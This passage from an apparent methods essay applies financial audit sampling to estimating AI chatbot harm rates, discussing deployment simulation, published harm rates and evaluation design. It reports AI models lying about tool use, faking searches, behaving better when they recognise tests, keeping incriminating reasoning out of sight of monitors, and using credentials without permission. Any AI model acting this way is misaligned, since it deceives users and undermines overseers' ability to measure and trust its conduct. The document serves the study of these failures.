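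A small error can meet that test if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a breach of a loan agreement, increases managers' bonuses or conceals an illegal transaction. It may also do so if it affects a small part of the business that managers have described as important to the company's future. Intent also matters, because managers who deliberately misstate earnings presumably expect the change to influence investors. The SEC's staff think that investors would want to know if managers made a practice of misstating earnings by just less than the threshold.

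On the bulletin's 25th anniversary, Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (2024) reported that experts saw no need to change it, although people might need better training in how to apply it.

Many of the factors auditors weigh have counterparts in AI. A harmful reply to a child, or one that breaks the law, may matter even if the overall harm rate is tiny. A high harm rate in a small product for schools may matter more than the same rate elsewhere, especially if the company advertises that product as safe. A company that knows its tolerable rate is 0.1 percent could also narrow its definition of harm until the measured rate falls to 0.09 percent.

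### Tolerable rates for harms

Auditors who follow the SEC's advice still begin with an amount of money. Harms have no comparable unit, and auditors of large online platforms in the EU face the same problem. The nearest substitute is to sort harmful outputs by severity and set a tolerable rate for each tier. Suppose a model produces 10 million outputs a day and the company sets the illustrative limits below.

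| Tier | Example | Tolerable rate | Harmful outputs permitted a day | Outputs to check from one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | An insulting reply | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,995 |
| Serious | Medical advice that could injure the user | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | about 295,000 |
| Catastrophic | Usable instructions for a biological weapon | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 9.5 million |

The last column gives the random sample size needed for a 95 percent chance of including at least one harmful output if the day contained exactly the permitted number.

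People can judge daily counts more easily than rates, which can sound stricter than they are. If a model produces 10 million replies a day, a limit of 1 in 1,000 permits 10,000 insulting replies a day, and a limit of 1 in 10 million permits one set of weapon instructions a day.

Sampling takes little work for the minor tier. For the serious tier, one person spending two minutes per output would need about five years of full-time work to check a single day's sample. For the catastrophic tier, the tester would have to read almost every output. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any items for which they cannot justify accepting sampling risk, and to leave those items out of the sample. A company could follow this rule by running an automated filter over every output. That would remove the sampling risk, but the company would then depend on the filter not making mistakes.

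One objection to using audit sampling for AI outputs is that harms do not offset each other or add up. An overstated asset and an understated one can cancel out in a ledger's total, but a thousand helpful answers do nothing for a person injured by a bad one, and no number of insults is equivalent to instructions for making a weapon.

Accountants do not always let one error offset another. In an example from the SEC's staff, a company materially overstates its revenue and overstates its expenses by the same amount. Its profit is correct, but its financial statements are still materially misleading. But the staff do require auditors to add errors together.

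Separate tiers answer much of the objection because, unlike a single weighted score, they don't require anyone to decide how many insults equal one set of weapon instructions. Suppose a minor harm counts as 1 point, a serious one as 100 and a catastrophic one as 10,000. Each limit in the table is then worth 10,000 points, for a total of 30,000. If the company only had to keep its total below 30,000, it could eliminate every insult and use the spare points for a second set of weapon instructions each day, which separate limits would prohibit.

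An unweighted harm rate would be even less informative. Together, the three limits permit 10,101 harmful outputs a day, and 99 percent of them are insults. If serious harms doubled from 100 to 200 a day, the total would rise by only 1 percent.

Someone has to decide which tier each output belongs in, and in this example moving a type of output from serious to minor makes the limit a hundred times looser. Harms within a tier still count as equal. If the tester publishes a separate 95 percent upper bound for each tier, the chance that at least one of the three bounds is too low can be as high as 15 percent. Requiring the model to pass all three tests avoids this last problem, because a model that exceeds the limit in any tier has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that tier's test.

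### Giving larger items a better chance of selection

Auditors can use dollar amounts to choose what to examine as well as to set the threshold. In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor samples individual dollars from the ledger and examines the invoices that contain them. For *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed the national offices of the Big Four accounting firms and two other international firms with open-ended questions. Four of the six emphasised statistical methods for tests of details, and monetary-unit sampling was the dominant method.

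The sample size comes from a short formula:

sample size = book value × factor / tolerable misstatement

At 95 percent confidence the factor is 3, as in the rule of three. If the invoices total $10 million and the tolerable misstatement is $300,000, the auditor needs 10,000,000 × 3 / 300,000, or 100 items. If $300,000 of the total were false, 3 percent of the dollars would be false, and 100 randomly chosen dollars would all be genuine only about 4.8 percent of the time (0.97 to the 100th power).

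The auditor divides $10 million by 100, which gives an interval of $100,000, then picks a random starting point in the first $100,000 and selects every 100,000th dollar from there. An invoice for $1,000 has a 1 percent chance of selection, and an invoice for $100,000 or more is certain to be selected. Suppose there are 10,000 invoices and the false $300,000 consists of three invoices for $100,000 each. Monetary-unit sampling would select all three, while a simple random sample of 100 invoices would include at least one only about 3 percent of the time.

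The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, published in 2023, compared the sample-size calculators of seven large UK firms on a similar problem. The population was worth £31.5 million, performance materiality was £1.2 million, and the auditor had no other evidence to rely on. A factor of 3 gives 79 items. The firms' calculators gave between 71 and 79, so firms evidently agree on the arithmetic in such cases.

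The method is good at finding overstatement because an invoice cannot be overstated by more than its recorded amount. It is much worse at finding understatement. A $500,000 debt that the company recorded as $5,000 has only a 5 percent chance of being selected.

Conversation logs do not record severity, so a tester who wants to select severe outputs more often needs a proxy that is available before reading them, such as a filter's score, the topic of the request or the user's age. The tester also has to know each output's chance of selection to correct the estimate afterwards.

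Suppose a filter flags 100,000 of the day's 10 million outputs, and the tester checks 1,000 flagged outputs and 1,000 unflagged ones. If 50 of the flagged outputs checked are harmful, the estimate for the flagged group is 5,000 a day. If none of the unflagged outputs checked is harmful, the upper bound for that group is still about 0.3 percent of 9.9 million, or nearly 30,000 a day. Most of the remaining uncertainty is therefore about the outputs that the filter did not flag. The amount on an invoice limits how far it can be overstated, but a low filter score does not limit how harmful an output can be. Weapon instructions in a language that the filter handles badly can receive a low score, just as the $500,000 debt was recorded as $5,000.

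### Relying on other evidence

A factor of 3 assumes that the sample is the only evidence. The audit risk model shows how other evidence can reduce it. In its shorter form, a single detection risk, the chance that the auditor's own work misses a material error, replaces the last two terms of the PCAOB's formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, describe 5 percent as a common rule of thumb for audit risk.

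If inherent risk and control risk are both 1, detection risk has to be 5 percent, and the factor is −ln(0.05), or 3.0. If the auditor trusts the company's controls enough to set control risk at 0.5, detection risk can rise to 10 percent. The factor is then −ln(0.10), or 2.3, and the sample in the invoice example shrinks from 100 items to 77. Each further halving of control risk lowers the factor by another 0.7.

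Firms sometimes reduce the factor much further. One firm that Christensen and colleagues surveyed accepted 30 percent confidence from a sample when it considered inherent and control risk low and its analytical procedures (comparisons of the company's figures with what the auditor would expect) effective. At 30 percent confidence the factor is 0.36, which would cut the 100 invoices to 12.

Control risk is the probability that a material error has got past the controls, not the share of errors that get past them. If a chatbot's unfiltered harm rate is four times the tolerable rate, a safety filter that blocks half of all harmful outputs still leaves it at twice the tolerable rate, so control risk is 100 percent, not 50 percent. To justify a figure of 50 percent, the tester would need evidence that the harm rate after filtering is as likely to be below the tolerable rate as above it.

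The product of control risk and detection risk is the chance that the harm rate is too high and the sample misses the problem. The reader of a favourable report wants the chance that the harm rate is too high given that the model has passed. Suppose 100 models are tested, control risk is 50 percent and detection risk is 10 percent. Fifty models exceed the limit, and five of them pass. If all of the other 50 pass too, 5 of the 55 passes are wrong, which is about 9 percent, compared with the 5 percent given by the product.

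### When the safeguard and the test fail together

The multiplication is valid only if detection risk is the chance of missing an error that has already got past the controls. Testers can easily underestimate this risk if they measure how well they detect errors in general.

Suppose control risk is 50 percent, and trials on many kinds of harmful output suggest a detection risk of 10 percent. Multiplying them gives an audit risk of 5 percent. But the outputs that get past the filter may also be harder for the grader to recognise. If that raises detection risk to 20 percent, audit risk is 10 percent. If the grader misses all of them, every sample will look clean, and audit risk is 50 percent however many outputs the tester checks.

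This overlap is likely if the company uses the same language model as filter and grader, or two models with similar training. If the filter misses a harmful reply written in code, the grader may well miss it too. Accountants face the same problem with fraud, since a manager who forges an approval to get a payment past the controls may also forge the invoice that the auditor later examines. An AI tester can check for overlap by having people label a sample of outputs that passed the filter, then counting how many of the harmful ones the grader missed.

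The PCAOB requires auditors to treat two or more controls as a single control if they reduce the risk only in combination. A company whose request filter and reply filter work only as a pair could therefore claim one reduction in risk for them, not two.

Some audit guidance adds together the confidence levels from different sources of evidence, which would not be justified even if the sources were independent. The web version of the FRC's sampling review, which an AI tool converted from the original document, describes an example in which 60 percent confidence from controls and 30 percent from a sample add up to the required 90 percent. If the two sources were independent, the chance that both failed would be 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 percent, so the combined confidence would be only 72 percent. To reach 90 percent, the sample would have to provide 75 percent confidence, which would require a sample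 nearly four times as large.

The review also reports that auditors interpret a 95 percent confidence level as a 95 percent probability that the balance is free of material misstatement. The sample alone cannot give that probability, and the same is true for harm rates.

### How audit firms set their sample sizes

Firms differ in how much confidence they require. The FRC found that the seven UK firms generally aimed for 90 to 95 percent confidence on balances with a significant risk of misstatement, about 70 percent on medium-risk balances and 33 to 50 percent on low-risk ones. They treated analytical procedures as providing 40 to 60 percent confidence and data analytics as providing 20 to 60 percent. Statisticians cannot calculate such figures for procedures that do not involve sampling, so in most firms a central technical team sets the permitted range and the audit team chooses from a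 list of values.

The FRC examined working papers from eight inspections and findings from earlier ones. Audit teams often did not explain why they believed other procedures had provided assurance. In most cases where they had misjudged that assurance, they tested too few items to support a conclusion. In two cases they tested more than they needed to. Some firms also struggled at first to explain how their methods followed from the underlying statistics, partly because they had developed the models so long ago.

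For tests of controls, the usual inputs in the survey by Christensen and colleagues imply samples of 22 to 59 items. The smaller sample is for a tolerable rate of 10 percent at 90 percent confidence, and the larger is for 5 percent at 95 percent. The FRC found a wider range among the UK firms, from 10 to 60 items for controls that operate many times a day, although firms seldom used the extremes. A sample of 10 with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 21 percent, at 90 percent confidence, so a company that copied this sample size because auditors use it would learn very little about its chatbot.

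Two firms in the survey let auditors double the sample after finding a deviation and accept the control if no more turn up. This is a version of stopping when the result looks good. If the true failure rate is 10 percent, a sample of 22 will contain no deviations about 9.8 percent of the time. Allowing a second sample of 22 after a single deviation raises the chance of accepting the control to about 12.2 percent. Another firm preferred to change its other tests because it expected a larger sample to turn up more deviations.

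Auditors also make mistakes after they find an error. According to one firm's expert, teams sometimes fail to project an error onto the whole population because it looks small in the sample. Firms differed on whether an auditor could treat an error as an isolated case and not project it. One prohibited this, while another allowed it without outside consultation, and its auditors did so in fewer than half of the relevant tests. An AI tester may also be tempted to dismiss a harmful output as a fluke, particularly after the company has fixed the prompt that produced it.

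A research review by Elder and co-authors finds that auditors may underestimate risk so they can do less testing, although some of the evidence predates the current standards. It also notes that more recent studies find few errors in many of the populations auditors sample.

That low error rate makes it hard to judge the method by its results. US inspectors have recently found deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they examined, yet Doxey and colleagues conclude that audit opinions are extraordinarily accurate. Both can be true because an inspector may fault the evidence behind a correct opinion. If most companies' accounts contain no material error, even a weak test will usually lead to the right opinion. AI testers cannot assume that serious problems are equally rare in the models they test.

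### Picking items by eye

Auditors have long relied on selection by judgement. Hall (2002) surveyed practising auditors for *Sampling practices of auditors in public accounting, industry, and government* and found that they used non-statistical methods for most of their sampling. Fewer than 10 percent had been trained to counteract their own biases, and none reported using that training.

Haphazard selection is supposed to imitate a random draw. Hall, Herron and colleagues tested whether people can do this by asking 142 participants to select haphazard samples from two populations (*The effectiveness of increasing sample size to mitigate the influence of population*, 2001). The participants were final-year accounting students, and the populations were simulated, one of vouchers and one of items in inventory bins, according to the researchers' own summary in the Journal of Accountancy (*Haphazard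 Sampling and Selection Bias*, 2001). The size and location of the items influenced which ones the students chose.

Some experts had recommended samples up to twice as large to compensate for this bias. In the experiment, larger samples made no statistically significant difference in one population and only a minor one in the other. Suppose half of a company's vouchers are large, with an error rate of 2 percent, and half are small, with an error rate of 8 percent, so the overall rate is 5 percent. If auditors choose large vouchers 80 percent of the time, they should expect to find errors in 3.2 percent of their sample whether they pick 100 vouchers or 10,000, and the larger sample would only make them more confident in that wrong figure.

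The 2001 experiment tested students handling simulated vouchers, not experienced auditors, and it did not cover selection from a printed list. *Haphazard Sampling* (2013), by Hall and others, summarises three later experiments that compared haphazard selections from lists with random ones, and all three found differences. The researchers had expected auditors to save effort, aim for a varied sample and respond to the appearance of the entries. Aiming for variety is an understandable source of bias, because a mixed selection looks representative even if it gives rare items far too much weight.

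Audit firms have been slow to respond. Five of the six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed allowed haphazard selection in tests of controls, and only one of the five required a larger sample in return. Eight years later, the FRC found several cases in which the audit team had recorded haphazard selection as "random". In some cases, this may have made the team's projection of errors inaccurate. The FRC still sees a use for haphazard selection where no list exists, as when an auditor picks goods from a warehouse floor and checks that the company has recorded them. After the FRC's review, all seven firms agreed to consider naming random selection as their preferred method.

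A company with electronic logs of its model's outputs has even less reason to pick a sample by eye, since a computer can draw a random one in seconds.

### Hand-written prompt sets

In many AI safety tests, researchers write a set of prompts, such as the 520 in AdvBench, instead of drawing them from logs, and count how often the model gives a harmful answer. This is a form of judgmental sampling, but it is further from a random draw than haphazard selection is. An auditor who picks vouchers by eye at least picks real ones, while the researchers invent requests that users may never send.

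According to The Tax Adviser's *Managing tax audits using sampling techniques*, an examiner who selects records from known problem areas can find errors efficiently, but the sample is grossly biased as a guide to all the records. Similarly, a hand-picked prompt set can reveal that a model will explain how to make a weapon. It also allows a fair comparison of two versions of a model on the same requests, but neither result measures how often a deployed model produces harmful outputs.

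Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 26 of 520 test prompts, or 5 percent, and answers 10 million requests a day. The same test result would mean about 50 harmful outputs a day if 1 in 10,000 of those requests were like the test prompts, and about 5,000 if 1 in 100 were.

Both figures also leave out harmful replies to innocent requests, such as a wrong dose in answer to a question about a child's medicine. If the set contains only malicious requests, the model could score perfectly and still injure people this way.

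Choosing prompts for variety can also distort the result. If a test has ten prompts for each of 52 kinds of harm, each kind contributes equally to the score, even if users ask about one of them a thousand times as often as another. Weighting each kind by how often users ask about it could correct for this, but estimating those frequencies requires a sample of real conversations.

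## Random samples of real conversations

Unlike a hand-written prompt set, a chatbot's log records what users actually asked. The company that runs the chatbot can put an upper bound on the harm rate by grading a random sample from the log. But companies also want to know how a new model will behave before they release it, when the log contains none of its replies.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's way around this, deployment simulation, which is the closest AI counterpart to an audit sample. They take real conversations that users had with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and grade those replies to make a forecast. After release, they grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecast to see how far to trust the method.

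### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the older model. For each one, they delete everything after that message and have the new model write the next reply. If a user spent four turns describing a rash and then asked about a dose, the new model receives the whole exchange and answers the question about the dose.

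Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each reply against 20 definitions of misbehaviour. Eleven cover content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment, sexual content and unsafe replies about self-harm. Most of the other nine cover dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The share of replies that the grader flags in each category is the forecast for that category. An automated audit also searches for kinds of misbehaviour not on the list.

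Each simulation covers a single reply, so the user never responds to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes, for the same reason that auditors set a tolerable rate before sampling.

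The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. The team later found and corrected two mistakes in the figures it was comparing the forecasts with. The corrections made the simulation look worse, which is some reassurance that they weren't made to favor it, but the final results are no longer strictly blind.

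### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues report the following rates per 100,000 replies, among others. The outcomes for GPT-5.4 cover two weeks, starting one week after its release.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
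| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Some of these forecasts were very accurate. For example, the rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the three releases. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

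The researchers compared the simulation with a test that OpenAI already used for release decisions, a set of hard prompts selected from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Across the three releases, 13 rates in the nine categories that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the hard prompts only seven. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not show a change.

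Thirteen cases is a small sample, and only four come from GPT-5.4, the one release with forecasts frozen in advance. The simulation got all four right. With smaller changes included, it was right in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for the hard prompts.

The simulation did less well against the assumption that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model, a method that takes much less work. The researchers scored both methods by how improbable the observed counts would have been if the forecasts were true. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average, so the result did not support their main hypothesis.

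Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. It had the smaller error in only three of the nine categories that changed less. The first comparison favours the simulation because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5 times in every category selected for changing that much, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be. The simulation can also wrongly predict that a harm will become less common. It predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth.

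The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own conversations and compared the simulated rates with the real ones. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference beyond chance had to come from the simulation.

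Most of the largest errors had this cause. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the system that serves users, which they have since fixed. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Imperfect simulation is a major source of non-sampling risk for deployment simulation. Auditors don't face this problem when they examine a real payment, because nobody has to re-create it.

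### What a search for new misbehaviour can rule out

The researchers also registered a prediction that no new type of misaligned behaviour, meaning one they had not thought to list, would occur in GPT-5.4's real traffic at a rate of about 0.003 percent (roughly 1 in 35,000 replies) or more.

This is a version of the zero-failure test. With a sample of about 700,000, the rule of three would give a bound of 0.0004 percent, or about 1 in 233,000. The registered limit is nearly seven times higher because the researchers made two allowances.

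They assumed that the audit could overlook a behaviour that appeared only a few times, and would be certain to find it only if it appeared at least 10 times. They also allowed for up to 10 new types, any of which the audit might miss. To keep the overall chance of error at 5 percent, they limited the chance of missing each type to a tenth of that. The limit is therefore the lowest rate θ for which:

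P(fewer than 10 cases among 700,000 replies at rate θ) ≤ 0.05 / 10

At the rule-of-three rate, the sample would contain three cases on average. Allowing for 10 types raises that average to 5.3, and also requiring at least 10 cases of a type raises it to 20. Twenty cases in a sample of 700,000 is a rate of 0.00286 percent.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new type of misbehaviour, which was consistent with the claim. But the calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears 10 times or more, and the evidence for that is thin. When the researchers ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model. They call this limited evidence because calculator hacking is a single, relatively common behaviour. A company could test the assumption by planting known kinds of misbehaviour in the sample and counting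 how many the audit finds.

The method cannot reliably measure much rarer failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10 percent, and raising that to 95 percent would take 30 million conversations. OpenAI does not expect the method, as tested, to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It presents deployment simulation as a complement to red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave.

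### Conversations left out of the sample

The population of interest is everything the model writes for anyone, but the sampling frame in this study was much narrower. It included only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's own staff, the coding tool Codex and all traffic through the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. For technical reasons, it also left out conversations with file attachments. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates best represent the conversations that remained.

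Some of these exclusions probably correlate with harm. A person who wants help with a crime has a reason to choose a temporary chat or to opt out of data sharing. A company using the API may write its own instructions for the model and serve children or patients. But enterprise users may well ask for harmful content less often than the public, so the sample could overestimate or underestimate the overall rate of harmful outputs.

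Even a moderate difference in harm rates matters if the missing part is large. If the frame covered 60 percent of replies and had a harm rate of 10 per 100,000, while the remaining 40 percent had a rate of 50, the true overall rate would be 26. As with unrecorded debts, a larger sample from the same frame would not reveal the gap. The company could instead draw separate samples from its excluded products where contracts and privacy rules allow, or limit its claim to the traffic it sampled.

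Harm rates also drift while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates and found that, for the median category, rates varied more within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. The reverse was true for the categories with the most variation. Users' habits may explain only part of the drift, because OpenAI also changed the model's standing instructions during these periods.

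An upper bound based on two weeks in March doesn't establish the rate in June. Like auditors who test a control before the year ends, an AI company would have to keep drawing new samples. To support an upper bound of 10 harmful replies per 100,000 each week, it would need to check about 30,000 new replies from that week, even if none were harmful.

Forecasts can also be wrong because users may ask a more capable model for different things. This change in requests mattered less than expected across the GPT-5 series, but the researchers warn against assuming the same after a large jump in capability. They suggest replaying the most recent conversations available.

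### When a model recognises a test

Unlike an invoice, which stays the same when an auditor selects it, a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would with a real user. The sampled replies would then no longer represent those that users receive. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intended.

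If a model answers 1 percent of real requests harmfully but never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 percent of test prompts, its measured harm rate will be about 0.2 percent. A sample of 2,000 test prompts would typically produce four harmful replies, giving an upper bound of about 0.5 percent, half the true rate.

A sample drawn from the log afterwards largely avoids this problem, because the model wrote the replies to real users before anyone selected them. Deployment simulation avoids it less fully, since the model writes its replies for the test, but the conversations are still real. To check how much difference this made for GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues compared real use and simulation with several kinds of conventional test, including tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend) and for reward hacking (gaming how a task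 is scored).

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Model's reasoning discusses how it is graded or monitored | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The detector in the first row was a separate copy of GPT-5.2, which the researchers asked to judge whether each conversation was real. The result shows that the model can tell the difference when asked, but not whether it would notice unprompted. The detector relied heavily on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. In all three rows, the simulation is much closer to real use than to conventional tests.

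Agents are harder to simulate because they act through tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other systems hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues gave this second model the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a detector then had to identify the real run in a pair of real and simulated runs, it chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked these aids, the detector chose wrongly only 11.6 percent of the time.

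OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, applies the method to 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. A monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs (0.063 percent) for serious misbehaviour, such as using a login credential without permission, and 73 runs (0.135 percent) by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. It flagged neither model at the highest severity level, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. For such actions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 tasks of this kind, assuming the monitor would have recognised them.

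GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. OpenAI gives less weight to the 0.76 percent figure because several different models produced that traffic. It prefers to judge realism by the detector, which wrongly labeled Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6 percent of the time. OpenAI also found that reasoning about grading and monitoring was almost equally common in the simulation and in real use.

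When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had voiced awareness of a test, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This supports the view that Astra is better behaved, but the comparison excludes only awareness that a model puts into words. OpenAI also reports in the same document that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra's silence about a test is therefore weaker evidence that it was unaware of one than the same silence was for earlier models.

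Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had the same problem on a larger scale. In its tests, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

### Sampling without access to the logs

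Outside auditors usually cannot sample a company's private conversations. They could instead sample WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. Participants got free access to two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, after agreeing to the publication of their anonymised chats.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested the substitute by replaying about 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations with newer models and comparing the results with real traffic. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, they were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

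The companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), covered five models and 19 categories. In it, 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That margin is much wider than ordinary sampling error. If an auditor found 10 harmful replies among 100,000, the binomial calculation would give an upper bound of 17 per 100,000, while a factor of 11 would give a plausible range of about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

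The replayed conversations revealed some problems specific to new models. In the replays, GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often as it did in real use, although the original conversations took place years before that behaviour appeared. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that 100,000 replies give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003 percent. That rate matches the limit their colleagues registered for a sample seven times larger, but only because the calculation assumes the search finds every case.

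WildChat is a poor guide to how models behave as agents. Its errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agent work, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished tasks, than for the rest. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the replayed conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting. The comparison was also made against ChatGPT traffic, which contains far fewer agent tasks than Codex traffic, so it doesn't show how well WildChat would predict the behavior of coding agents.

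A model's private reasoning helps a grader recognise dishonesty, but outsiders usually cannot see it either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know what the model really believed, the error grew about threefold.

An outside auditor could use the same conversations to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag any reply it considered misaligned. They then compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to look for serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both rankings, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. The researchers are unsure whether the WildChat method detects signs of serious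 misbehaviour or whether both methods mostly measure general quality. They acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. An auditor also can't determine from a ranking whether even the best model meets a tolerable rate.

### Rates that developers have published

Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against published harm rates from live traffic. These rates did not generally improve from one model to the next. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, sexual content rose from 69 to 110 per 100,000 replies and harassment from 32 to 63, while violent wrongdoing fell from 35 to 16. For GPT-5.4, the rates for the 11 kinds of prohibited content add up to about 312 per 100,000, more than a third of it sexual content. If no reply fell into more than one category, the grader flagged about 0.31 percent of the sampled replies.

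OpenAI now includes such estimates in its release documents, but as forecasts. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, sampling uniformly from users who allow the use of their data and leaving out conversations with images or other media. It forecast that sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies and that harmful replies about mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. OpenAI tested each change at the 10 percent level without correcting for the number of categories, so up to one comparison in ten may look significant even if nothing has changed.

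The document also forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies, about a seventh of the rate that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4. Readers can't tell from this whether harassment fell. OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since the GPT-5.5 release that it considered a fair check of its earlier forecasts infeasible, and it promised to prioritize such checks. A financial auditor who changed the definition of a deviation between two years would have the same trouble comparing them. OpenAI could avoid this problem by running the old and new procedures on the same sample whenever it makes a change.

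Published rates from real conversations are also easy to confuse with results from selected prompts. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of AI safety in mental health, reports that GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses to 29 percent of 1,000 test prompts about self-harm and suicide. On OpenAI's own hard prompts about self-harm, the rate was 4.7 percent. In live traffic, it was 0.005 percent of replies. The definitions of harm differ, and the model settings may too, but much of the gap arises because most ChatGPT conversations are not about self-harm.

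The low figure measures how often ChatGPT produces such replies across all its conversations. A person in crisis, or a regulator concerned about such people, needs the rate among conversations about self-harm. If one reply in 1,000 were about self-harm, 5 harmful replies per 100,000 would mean that 5 percent of replies on that subject were harmful. To measure that rate directly, a company would have to identify those conversations in its log and draw a separate random sample from them.

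## Estimating harms too rare to appear in a test

Even a large random sample of real conversations is of little use for estimating the rarest harms. To support the claim that at most 1 in 10 million replies helps someone build a biological weapon, a company would need to check about 30 million replies and find none that do. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare harms from far fewer replies. Some make harmful replies artificially common, then correct the estimate to account for this. Others measure how close each request comes to producing a harmful reply, and extrapolate.

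### Which request arrives, and which reply the model gives

Chance affects a chatbot's harm rate in two ways. It determines which request arrives, and then which of many possible replies the model gives, because most chatbots choose each word partly at random. If p(x) is the probability that the model answers request x harmfully, then:

harm rate = average of p(x) over all the requests that users send

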